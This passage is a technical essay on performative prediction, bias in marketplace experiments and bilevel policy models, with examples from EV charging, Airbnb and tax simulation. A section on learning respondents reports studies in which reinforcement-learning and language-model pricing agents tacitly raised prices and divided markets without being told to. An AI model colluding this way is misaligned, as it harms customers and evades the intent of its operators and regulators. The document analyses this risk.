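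The result comes from a randomized experiment with real drivers, but the transformers were imaginary, and real neighbors may have more similar habits. When Bailey and colleagues tested this by grouping similar cars together, overloads became more frequent in both the control and off-peak groups, and the difference between them stayed about the same. Scheduling may also have a drawback, because 20 of its 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group. Software faults explain nine of those departures. Drivers who stayed overrode the schedule in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

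Automation can make the timing even more uniform. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, recorded car charging at 96 British homes where a company's software scheduled it for each household's cheap hours, typically 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. When they used these records to simulate two local power networks, a new demand peak formed at about 1 a.m. It exceeded the evening peak once 30 percent of homes had electric cars, and at its highest was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network.

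Samende and colleagues found the same 30 percent threshold in every network they simulated, and they take this as a sign that the problem could be universal. But the simulations all used charging records from the same trial, so they provide little evidence about places with other tariffs or software. Samende and colleagues propose paying charging companies to spread demand out and stay within a capacity set by the network operator. They have not yet tested the payments in real-time operation.

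The effect could also reach the national grid. NESO's *Resilient EV Charging*, a report from Great Britain's system operator, considers a future with 12 to 26 million electric cars in 2035. If 2 percent of their home chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. Random delays make the jump more gradual but do less to reduce the peak that follows, because chargers that start within ten minutes of one another and run for three hours still nearly all overlap. NESO also warns that half-hourly prices are too coarse to produce smooth demand.

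These chargers follow simple schedules, but AI agents that respond to the same signal could have a similar effect. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) describes a local pricing anomaly caused by hundreds of agents responding to one signal at once. The government asks industry how to assure the whole system rather than each application. Energy Systems Catapult, a British research body, warns that algorithms with conflicting objectives could also cause oscillations. Both describe possible risks rather than actual incidents.

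### Updating a policy on the data it created

An operator who sees an unexpected peak will naturally update the model and look for a better policy. This would fail in the town from the first section, where households overloaded the 100 MW line at night by shifting their own demand. It would fail even if the operator repeated the process after every overload, each time entering the new household demand, finding a new schedule and having it verified.

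| Round | Household night demand in the model | Cars charging at night | Verified night load | Actual night load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 MW | 25 MW | 95 MW | 107.5 MW |
| 2 | 82.5 MW | 17.5 MW | 100 MW | 107.5 MW |
| 3 | 90 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 107.5 MW |
| 4 | 97.5 MW | 2.5 MW | 100 MW | 107.5 MW |

As before, households use whatever capacity the cars leave free. By the fifth round, households alone use 105 MW at night, so no schedule can pass. All four proofs were correct for the data they were based on.

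Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ is the list of numbers that defines the policy (in Lucas's equations it described people's behavior). D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when θ is in force. Retraining means choosing the next θ to minimize the average loss, a measure of error or cost, on data from the current D(θ). The theory assumes a limit on how strongly people respond:

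W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right side is the size of the policy change multiplied by the sensitivity ε (unrelated to earlier uses of ε). W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, W would be the shortest average distance the earth would have to move to turn one pile into the other.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable policy if

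ε < γ/β

where γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the policy change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable policy by at most εβ/γ.

The appliance example is a special case. Suppose the operator publishes a price forecast θ, the appliances respond to it, and the operator then uses the resulting price as the next forecast. That price is a constant minus b·d·θ, so ε equals b·d. If the loss is the squared forecast error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition is again b·d < 1.

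The requirement that the loss curve upward matters for scheduling software, which often minimizes a bill that rises in a straight line with the amount bought. Suppose a 100 MW fleet can charge in either of two hours that would otherwise have the same price, and charging entirely in one hour raises that hour's price by £2. The other hour then looks cheaper in the new data, so the software moves the whole fleet there, then back again the next night. The fleet would keep switching even if it moved the price by only a penny. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a straight-line loss can cause this switching however small ε is. Adding a penalty that grows with the square of the amount charged in each hour would let the schedule settle on an even split.

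*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several past rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on data from only the latest round.

### Stable policies that are not optimal

A policy that has stopped changing may still be a bad one. If the town's operator stopped charging cars at night, further updates would change nothing, but the night load would still be 107.5 MW.

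Perdomo and colleagues call a policy stable if no other policy has a lower loss on the data that the stable policy produces. A policy is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each policy is judged on the data it would itself produce. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe a bank. Suppose half of the bank's borrowers look risky and half look safe. If the bank's forecasts had no influence, 70 percent of the risky-looking borrowers and 30 percent of the safe-looking ones would default. For every percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50, the actual default rate moves 0.2 points from that baseline in the same direction.

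The stable forecasts are 75 and 25 percent, and both come true. The optimal forecasts are about 83 and 17 percent, but the actual default rates are then about 77 and 23 percent. These forecasts are less accurate as probabilities but have a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because they make defaults more predictable. Some risky borrowers default who would not have under the stable forecasts. "Optimal" refers only to the loss the bank chose to minimize, so a proof of optimality would not account for the harm to those borrowers.

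The distance between a stable and an optimal policy is at most

2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. If people respond weakly, retraining therefore ends close to the optimum. With a stronger response, the bound can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable policy is the worst one available whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β). Retraining still converges until ε reaches γ/β, so between those values it reliably leads to the worst policy.

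### How far a verified value can move

The sensitivity ε also limits how wrong a proof can become. Suppose a verifier calculates the expected value of some outcome under a new policy, using data from the old one. Let L now be the most that this outcome can change for each unit of change in the data. The limit follows in three steps:

1. Changing the policy by ‖θ − θ′‖ moves the data by an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
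2. Moving a data point by some distance changes its outcome by at most L times that distance.
3. The expected outcome therefore changes by at most L × ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose the town's operator replaces hourly prices with a fixed night discount, and each £1 of discount changes the night load by at most 1.25 MW. The data point is the load itself, so L is 1 when the outcome is the expected load. A discount of up to £4 can add at most 5 MW to the verified figure of 95 MW, so the expected load stays within the 100 MW limit.

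A specification about the probability of an overload is harder to protect. An overload is a yes-or-no outcome that flips at 100 MW, so no finite L describes it. The verifier can replace it with a score that rises steadily from 0 at 95 MW to 1 at 100 MW and stays at 1 above that. The average score is never less than the probability of an overload, and the score's L is 0.2 per megawatt. If the verifier proves that the average score is at most 0.001 on the old data, a discount of just £1 raises the guaranteed limit to 0.001 + 0.2 × 1.25, or about 0.25. The real probability may be much lower, but the limit must cover the case where the response falls on the worst nights.

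All of this depends on knowing ε, which is hard to estimate because it has to cover every pair of policies the operator might use. An experiment that compares two policies gives only a lower bound on ε, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, if people ignore discounts below £5 but all respond at £5, tests of smaller discounts will find no response. Past records have the limitation Lucas described, since patterns of behavior recorded under old policies may not hold under a new one.

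More data from the old policy does not remove the problem. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that if a learner knows the population's response only to within some range, part of the resulting error remains. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops a method for measuring uncertainty about policies that change their own data. Its tests use synthetic data, partly synthetic education data and a system that routes work among language models, so the method's accuracy in a live market is unknown.

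A related measure is how much one firm could change people's behavior. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause with a single action. If a firm's performative power is P, none of its actions can move a verified expected value by more than L × P.

A firm with little performative power can safely optimize on existing data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have no performative power, because customers leave a firm that demands too much of them. A town's only grid operator may have a lot of it. Performative power is measured one firm at a time, so it would not capture the combined effect of many small firms, such as the ten battery fleets that ran the same software.

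Like ε, performative power is easier to bound from below than from above. An experiment on one action gives only a lower bound, because another action might have a larger effect. But an investigator can run such an experiment without modeling the market or knowing what the firm is trying to achieve.

### When the respondents are learning algorithms

The theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same policy twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when the respondents are learning algorithms, because their reactions depend on their past interactions.

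Economists have studied this mainly through pricing. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from experience how much profit to expect from each action in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and nobody instructed them to cooperate. If one seller cut its price, the others cut theirs, and prices then gradually returned to the higher level. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such outcomes depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

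A small example shows why a high price can last without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each make £100 a day at the competitive price and £150 at a higher one. A seller that undercuts the other makes £220 for one day, after which both go back to £100. Undercutting gains £70 once and loses £50 on every later day. If a seller values each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, it keeps the high price when

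50δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 70

which means δ must be at least 0.58. The high price is then each seller's best response to the other, so a proof that both algorithms maximize their owners' profits would hold while customers overpaid.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German fuel stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), had no record of which stations used pricing algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at isolated ones. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. This suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, since better demand forecasting should have helped isolated stations too. The study doesn't show how the algorithms reached the higher prices.

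Language models can produce similar results with much less training. In a study by Fish and colleagues, summarized in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), language models set prices in simulated markets. They soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. *Institutional AI* describes other simulations, in which language models ran firms and chose how much of several products to sell. With a memory of earlier rounds, the models divided the products among themselves without talking to each other.

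Most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, which makes coordination easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the example, a seller with a δ of 0.5 would undercut its rival immediately. Real firms also differ in their models, instructions and data, so laboratory results may overstate the risk. The risk would be greater if many firms bought the same pricing agent from one supplier.

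Electricity regulators have begun to consider this possibility. In September 2025 the Australian Energy Market Commission released a report on whether AI systems could tacitly collude to raise power prices, according to PYMNTS's *Australia Warned of AI Collusion Risks in Power Market, AEMC Report Finds* (2025). The commission also said wider use of home batteries could have a stabilizing effect.

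## Why experiments on marketplaces misstate a policy's effect

An operator who doubts a model of people's behavior can first try the new policy on some of those people. Operators usually do this with an A/B test, which applies the change to a random half of the customers or products (the treatment group), leaves the other half alone (the control group) and compares the two. In a market the two halves compete with each other, so the comparison can be wrong even when the test is large and properly randomized. If a modeler then uses the result in a world model, the error carries over into the proof based on that model.

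### How one group takes from the other

An A/B test assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. This usually holds in a drug trial, where one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. It fails when units share customers, stock or drivers, because one unit's outcome then depends on the treatment given to others, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose 1,000 guests each book one of 2,000 holiday listings, so the average listing gets 0.5 bookings. A platform gives half the listings better photographs, and those 1,000 listings get 600 of the bookings. The other 1,000, the control group, get 400. The test shows a gain of 50 percent, but the extra bookings all came from the control group. If the number of guests is fixed, giving every listing better photographs would leave the average at 0.5.

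The platform could have randomized the guests instead, showing half of them the new photographs of every listing. Each half would then make 500 bookings, and the test would correctly show no gain. But this design fails when listings are scarce. Suppose 1,000 guests want 500 listings, and half the guests get an alert that helps them book faster. Those guests might book 300 of the listings, leaving 200 for the rest. The test would again show a 50 percent gain, although alerts for everyone would still produce 500 bookings.

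Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) prove in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* that randomizing customers estimates a policy's effect correctly when demand is very scarce, and that randomizing listings does so when supply is very scarce. Most markets lie in between, where both designs are biased.

Interference can also hide part of a policy's benefit. In Kenya, households that received no cash also became better off, so comparing recipients with these neighbors would have understated how much the transfers helped.

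### Measured bias at eBay and Airbnb

Blake and Coey (2014), in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, studied an email marketing experiment at eBay. A user who received an email may win an auction by outbidding a user who did not, which raises purchases in the treatment group and lowers them in the control group. According to Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*, simply comparing the two groups made the emails look about twice as effective as they were. Blake and Coey reached that figure by comparing auctions with mostly treatment-group bidders to auctions with mostly control-group bidders. This method accounts for competition within auctions but not between them, so some bias may remain.

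The best direct measurement comes from Airbnb. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run side by side on 2.6 million listings from March 16 to 21, 2019. Both raised the guest fee on some listings and lowered it on others. The researchers sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee listing by listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee.

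The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing with individual assignment, but reduced them by 0.277 with cluster assignment. The difference is about 20 percent of the first estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 11 to 29 percent. With individual assignment, guests who saw both high and low fees in the same search could switch to the cheaper listing. They could do this less often with cluster assignment, because similar listings all had the same fee.

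The 20 percent is a lower bound, because guests also compared listings from different clusters. Bias seemed larger where guests were scarce (29 percent) than where listings were scarce (12 percent), as theory predicts, but the difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), also reports a test of new price suggestions for hosts. The estimated bias in that test was 54 percent of the measured effect, but the test was too small to distinguish the bias from zero.

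Bias can also exceed the effect itself. In tests where the two groups share a budget, it can reach 230 percent of the effect, according to work cited by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The Price of Isolation*. These figures come from different changes on different platforms, so other operators can't use them as correction factors.

### When a price test points the wrong way

When an experiment tests prices, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. This can mislead even a platform that only wants to know whether a change helps, and that might therefore tolerate an exaggerated estimate.

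Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a week and makes £10 on each. If it raised every price by £1, it would lose 50 sales, and its profit would rise from £10,000 to £10,450. The firm tests the increase on half its products. Of the 500 customers who would have bought those products, 25 leave and another 50 switch to the half that did not change:

| | Units sold | Profit per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
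| Higher price | 425 | £11 | £4,675 |
| Old price | 550 | £10 | £5,500 |

The test shows a 15 percent loss from a change that would raise profit by 4.5 percent.

Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, show that for small price changes this error occurs in only one direction. If raising prices would reduce profit, the test always shows a reduction. A firm can therefore trust a result that favors an increase, but a result against one may be wrong, so a firm that follows such tests will tend to price too low. Using published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities, they found that randomizing listings, the usual way to test prices, could give the wrong sign for the change in profit in every market in the data. This finding comes from a calibrated model, and the study does not identify actual decisions that went wrong. They also derive a correction for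 the simplest test, but it requires the two groups to be the same size.

### Randomizing whole clusters

The Airbnb experiment's remedy was cluster randomization, which works to the extent that buyers choose within a cluster. If the 2,000 listings were in two towns and no guest would consider both, giving only one town the new photographs would show the true effect of zero.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues prove that clustering, even with badly chosen clusters, never makes the bias worse if the change pushes every treated seller's demand in the same direction and every spillover on competitors has the same sign. Badly chosen clusters may not reduce the bias much, however. The proof does not cover a pricing algorithm that raises some prices and cuts others, which is what an AI system in charge of prices would normally do.

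Randomizing by cluster gives a less precise estimate than randomizing the same number of listings individually. In the Airbnb experiment, the individually randomized part had about 647,000 listings and a standard error of 0.013 bookings. The clustered part had three times as many listings, which would ordinarily have cut the standard error to about 0.0075, but it was 0.012. Bookings for listings in the same cluster rise and fall together, so each listing adds less information.

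Holtz and Aral had found the same tradeoff in a simulation built on 8,855 Airbnb listings around Miami. Clustering reduced bias by up to 62 percent but raised the typical total error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to 75 percent. When total error rises, the more biased test without clustering would usually give an estimate closer to the true effect.

The problem is worst when only very large clusters are separate from one another. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has a sample of 100 if it randomizes by country. A power grid may be a single cluster, because everyone connected to it faces related prices.

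### Switching the whole market on and off

An operator with one market can compare it with itself at different times. *Experimental Design for Matching* (2026) describes switchback experiments, in which the entire platform alternates between the old and new policies, usually by the hour. Everyone in the market has the same policy at any moment, so nobody can take customers from a control group. Google used this design to test spreading traffic away from congested roads.

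The design assumes that one period does not affect the next. Suppose a grid operator tests a signal that triggers home batteries to sell power. The signal is on from 6 to 7 p.m., and the batteries sell everything they have, so they have nothing left to sell when it is off from 7 to 8. Comparing the two hours exaggerates how much power the signal adds, because the sales in the first hour caused part of the shortfall in the second.

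Longer periods reduce this carryover, but fewer of them fit in the test. A two-week test has 336 hourly periods or 14 daily ones. On Airbnb even a day would be too short, since guests often return over days or weeks before they book. Customers may also dislike a service that keeps changing. Li, Johari and colleagues find in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* that the standard analysis of a switchback wastes information when people queue for a limited supply.

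### Randomizing both sides

A platform can also randomize guests and listings at once and apply the change only when a treated guest views a treated listing. In the photograph example, with 500 guests and 1,000 listings in each group, the bookings would be:

| | Treated listings | Control listings |
|---|---|---|
| Treated guests | 300 | 200 |
| Control guests | 250 | 250 |

Treated guests made 50 more bookings than control guests at the treated listings and 50 fewer at the untreated ones, so the table shows that the photographs moved bookings between listings without adding any. A one-sided test of listings can't show this. A naive estimate from the same table still finds a gain of 29 percent, because it compares the 300 bookings by treated guests at treated listings with the average of the other three cells, 233.

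Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, propose comparing the cell where both sides are treated with the cell where neither is, and using the two mixed cells to correct for competition. In their model, when effects are small, the true effect lies between the naive estimate, which is always too high, and theirs, which is always too low. With half the listings treated, their estimate is less biased unless customers find not booking more than about 2.3 times as attractive as the platform's options. The proof depends on a simplified market with very many participants, but their estimate also had the lowest bias in most of their simulations of more realistic markets.

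Some changes cannot be applied to individual buyer-seller pairs. A tool that helps hosts set prices, for example, changes a listing for every guest who sees it. Estimates can also lose precision, especially when one side of the market is small. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) recovers some of that precision by adjusting for what each buyer and seller did before the experiment.

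A stricter version separates the groups completely. On a video platform, treated and control viewers each see only content from creators in their own group. Many platforms use this design to test changes that affect creators, but Shen and colleagues at Snap found that it changes the market it is meant to measure. They ran it with no policy change. When they kept viewers at 10 percent of the total but cut the share of creators those viewers could see from 70 to 10 percent, time spent watching newly surfaced content fell by 12.3 percent. It fell by 29.8 percent in a smaller cell with only 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

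Their explanation is that a viewer's engagement depends on the best match available, and a smaller catalog has a worse best match. It might seem that a large enough platform would escape this, since a tenth of a huge catalog is still huge. Whether it does depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If they follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of engagement lost when a fraction p of the catalog remains is approximately

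1 − p<sup>1/α</sup>

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches are more common. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula. With an α of 10, removing nine-tenths of the catalog costs about 21 percent of engagement, whether the catalog had ten thousand items or a million. With a thinner-tailed (exponential) distribution, the loss would fall from about 24 percent to 16 percent between those sizes.

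Both groups lose equally, so the comparison between them can still be fair. But it measures the policy's effect in a poorer market than the one where the platform will use it.

### Small price changes and a model of the market

Wager and Xu avoid separating anyone. They let participants interfere with one another and use a model to work out how much.

Take a ride-hailing app that is considering higher pay. Suppose a driver who expects to earn 1 percent more per hour works 1 percent longer, and the total number of rides is fixed. If the app pays a few random drivers 1 percent more per ride, they work 1 percent longer. If it pays everyone 1 percent more, total hours rise by h percent, and each driver gets about h percent fewer rides per hour. Hourly earnings then rise by only 1 − h percent, so

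h = 1 − h

and h is 0.5. A test on a few drivers would predict twice the true response.

The app measures how drivers react by randomly paying each one slightly more or slightly less. The changes average out, so the total supply of drivers barely moves, and every driver provides data. A standard regression gives the individual response (1 percent here), and the model converts it into the market response (0.5 percent). The app can then adjust everyone's pay a little in the better direction and repeat.

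The conversion is accurate only if the model is. If more drivers shorten waits, and shorter waits attract more riders, the number of rides is not fixed and 0.5 is too low. The method also assumes that all interference passes through a few totals, such as the number of drivers available. Wager and Xu suggest that road tolls and subsidies for renewable power would meet this assumption.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) extends the approach to markets where prices balance supply and demand. It shows that an ordinary randomized test measures only the direct effect, with prices held fixed. The test misses the effect that works through prices, which is the same product that Park and Yang use, and researchers can estimate it with data from small random fees or discounts.

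For example, suppose a heating device leads a household to use 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) more at night. For each penny that the night price rises, generators supply 1.5 kWh more per household and each household uses 0.5 kWh less. A test on a few homes shows an increase of 1 kWh per home. If every home gets the device, the price rises by half a penny and each household cuts back by 0.25 kWh, so the increase is only 0.75 kWh.

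This method needs no clusters, but it requires a large market in which a household's outcome depends only on its own treatment and on prices. It would have missed the harm to French job seekers, which did not come through wages. Like Park and Yang's method, it estimates the effect of a slightly wider rollout, not of treating every home instead of none.

### Evaluating a change from one allocation

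Some markets use a published rule to divide scarce places, such as school seats, among applicants. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) shows that the operator of such a market can work out the total effect of a small policy change from data on a single allocation, without comparing several markets or switching the policy on and off.

Suppose a college with 1,000 seats admits the applicants with the highest exam scores. It already gives some applicants a fee waiver at random and is considering a few more. The extra waivers would bring in ten more successful applicants, each of whom would gain £6,000 a year from attending. Comparing people with and without waivers suggests a total gain of £60,000. But the college still has 1,000 seats, so the cutoff score rises and ten others lose their places. The comparison doesn't measure their loss because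 the higher cutoff applies to both groups.

The people who lose their places were just above the old cutoff. Researchers can use regression discontinuity to estimate what admission is worth to them, by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with applicants just below it. If admission is worth £5,000 a year, the waivers have a net gain of £10,000. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers subtract this kind of cost from each person's outcome to get an adjusted outcome. Researchers can then use estimates of the adjusted outcomes to evaluate any small change to who gets the waiver.

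The method requires the researcher to know the allocation rule and see everyone's full application. It covers only small changes, because nobody has data on what would happen to applicants far from the cutoff if they were admitted or turned away. It also assumes that people do not change their applications in response to other people's and do not care who else gets in. An electricity auction also has a published rule, but generators choose their bids with their rivals' bids in mind, so the method would not apply there without further assumptions. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers establish what can be learned from such data in principle, but do not address how to estimate it from a limited sample.

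All these remedies require the experimenter to know roughly how one participant affects another. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026) uses a simulated market of learning firms to compare general-purpose methods that aren't given this knowledge. It also describes how an estimate can have the opposite sign to the effect on every unit. This can happen when the analysis leaves out part of the interference and neighboring units tend to get the same treatment, as they do by design in cluster randomization.

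### Entry, exit and learning

A well-designed test can remove the bias from competition and still miss slower responses. The Airbnb experiment lasted six days and changed fees only for listings that had been on the site for some time, so it could not show whether higher fees would make hosts leave or discourage new ones from joining. It also measured how guests reacted, not hosts. In the month before the test, only 21 percent of hosts had looked at another listing in their area, so few would have noticed a change in their competitors' fees within a week. Over a year, hosts with high fees might lower their prices to win back guests, and the loss of bookings would shrink.

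New entrants can also increase a policy's effect. Wager and Xu note that a subsidy for renewable power may draw in new producers who replace existing plants. A short test of the subsidy would measure how much more the current producers supply but would miss the new wind farms.

People may also treat a test as temporary. A household that gets cheap night power for two weeks might run the washing machine at night, but it would not buy a battery. In other cases, as with Lucas's investment tax credit, a temporary offer causes a stronger response than a permanent one. So the operator can't assume the long-run effect is larger than the measured one.

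Strategic responses can take even longer, because participants first have to find a weakness in the rules. Enron's early attempt to schedule power over a line that could not carry it came 13 months after California's electricity market opened, so a one-year trial would have missed it.

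## Models that include participants' best responses

A trial records only the responses people make while it runs. To predict responses to an untried policy, a modeler can write down what each participant wants and calculate which action would best achieve it. The world model then includes how people decide, instead of a record of their past behavior.

### A payment that looks like waste

Suppose a grid operator pays households £10 for each megawatt-hour of use they move from the evening to the night, and they move 100 MWh. At a payment of £r, they would move x = 10r MWh. The operator's value in pounds is

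60x − 0.2x² − rx

where 60x − 0.2x² is the saving on generation and rx is the cost of the payments.

In a model that fixes x at the observed 100, the payments have no effect, so the best policy is to cut r to zero, for a predicted value of £4,000. Real households would then move nothing, and the actual value would be zero. Updating the model to fix x at zero wouldn't help, because every payment would still appear equally useless.

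Substituting 10r for x makes the value 600r − 30r². This peaks at £3,000 when r = 10, so the operator was already paying the right amount.

The corrected calculation is a bilevel problem, in which one optimization problem contains another. It is also known as a Stackelberg model, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who proposed the idea in 1934. A leader commits to a policy, and each follower then chooses its best response. Here the operator chooses r to maximize its own value, knowing that households will choose x to maximize

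rx − x²/20

where x²/20 is their total inconvenience, in pounds. Moving one more megawatt-hour causes them about x/10 pounds of inconvenience, so they stop when x/10 reaches r, which gives x = 10r. With many followers, each one's choice has to be a best response to the others' choices as well as to the policy, so the inner problem becomes an equilibrium.

The town's operator would have avoided four overloads by using a bilevel model, which includes the households' response to each charging schedule. In that model, the night load is 107.5 MW under every schedule, so a verifier can reject them all before anyone tries one.

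The leader's best policy does not always produce the largest total gain. If the operator counted the households' inconvenience rather than what it pays them, the best payment would be £12, which would raise the total gain from £3,500 to £3,600. The operator stops at £10 because it would have to pay the higher rate on every megawatt-hour, including the 100 that households would already move at £10.

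The leader also has to keep its word. Once households have moved 100 MWh, the operator could save £1,000 by refusing to pay them, but this would work only once. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) compares two competing firms with and without a leader. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is £12 minus £1 for every unit the two firms sell. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each sells 4 units and earns £16. If one chooses first and anticipates the other's response, it sells 6 units and earns £18, while its rival sells 3 and earns £9. With the rival still selling 3, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 4.5 units, so its advantage depends on the rival believing that it won't.

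### Reducing two problems to one

The households' best response has a simple formula, but most best responses do not. The usual method is to replace each follower's problem with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which its solution must satisfy. The leader can then solve a single problem, which *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) calls a mathematical programming problem with equilibrium constraints.

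Suppose households won't bother to move anything for £2 or less. Their conditions are

r − 2 − x/10 + μ = 0, x ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, μx = 0

where μ is how far the payment falls short of £2. The condition μx = 0 means that at least one of the two must be zero: either households move some use and there is no shortfall, or they move none.

This condition makes the leader's problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the point halfway between any two allowed solutions is also allowed, and a solver that keeps making small improvements will reach the best solution. Here, a payment of r = £0 gives x = 0 and μ = 2, while r = £12 gives x = 100 and μ = 0. The point halfway between them, with r = £6, x = 50 and μ = 1, breaks the condition. At £6, households would actually move 40 MWh.

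A solver that searches by making small changes can therefore miss the best payment. The operator's value is zero for every payment up to £2, so a solver that starts at £1 finds no improvement and stops there. The best payment is about £11.67, which gives the operator a value of about £2,800.

To avoid this, software can solve the problem once with x = 0 and once with μ = 0 and keep the better result. But 20 such conditions produce about a million combinations. Branch-and-bound methods can rule out many of them without solving each one, but the worst cases remain hard. As Salas explains, bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every equation is linear, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

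The KKT conditions also require the follower's problem to be convex, an assumption that *Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2021) describes as common to all such reformulations. A household's decision about whether to buy a battery doesn't meet this requirement, because the household can't buy part of a battery. *Relaxation methods for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2024) adds a technical requirement on the follower's constraints.

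*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) points to an alternative that does not need convexity. This alternative requires the follower's payoff to be at least as high as the best payoff available under the policy. In the original example, that condition is rx − x²/20 ≥ 5r², and only x = 10r satisfies it. However, the solver needs the follower's best payoff for every policy it considers.

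### When followers have several best responses

Suppose now that households would move up to 100 MWh and that each megawatt-hour moved causes them exactly £5 of inconvenience. At a payment of £5 per megawatt-hour, they don't care whether they move 100 MWh, none or anything in between. The operator's value could be £3,500 if they move all of it or zero if they move none.

An optimistic bilevel model assumes that indifferent followers choose what is best for the leader, so the optimal payment is £5 and the predicted value is £3,500. A pessimistic model assumes that they choose what is worst for the leader. Its predicted value is zero at £5, but at £5.01 households strictly prefer to move all 100 MWh, and the value is £3,499. Smaller increases bring the value closer to £3,500, but it never gets there, so the pessimistic problem has no exact solution. In practice, the operator would add a penny.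 Salas gives an abstract example of a pessimistic problem that also has no exact solution.

The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic versions matters more for a safety specification. Suppose the line has room for only 60 MWh of extra night use. The £5 payment passes an optimistic check because moving 60 MWh is one of the households' best responses. But moving 100 MWh would suit them just as well, and it would overload the line. A proof of safety therefore has to cover every best response. The pessimistic version does this but is harder to solve, and researchers are still looking for better ways to reduce it to a single-level problem, as in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026).

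### Planners and participants that learn together

When a model is too complicated to solve with equations, researchers can let simulated participants learn their best responses by trial and error. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated government and simulated workers this way. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and each tries to end up with as much money as possible for as little labor as possible. The government sets tax rates for each of ten years and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

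Training the government and the workers at the same time is unstable. Whenever the government changes the tax, the workers' existing behavior stops being their best response, and the government can't evaluate the tax accurately until they have adapted. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in labor costs and taxes and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the government began to optimize.

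The researchers first tested the method in a simple economy where each worker makes a single choice. The learned tax closely matched the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for the optimal tax in such a setting. In the house-building economy with four workers, the learned tax outperformed Saez's formula by about 8 percent on a measure of welfare and 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2 and 9 percent.

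Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, called the elasticity. A standard regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to interactions between workers. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials, and the poorest workers, who sold them, earned less. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

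Zheng and colleagues write that their method is not subject to the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. The workers do change their actions, but their goals and the set of actions available to them stay fixed, and they can't hide income or move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in the ways modeled. Zheng and colleagues considered only rational behavior and said the results were not ready for use as real policy.

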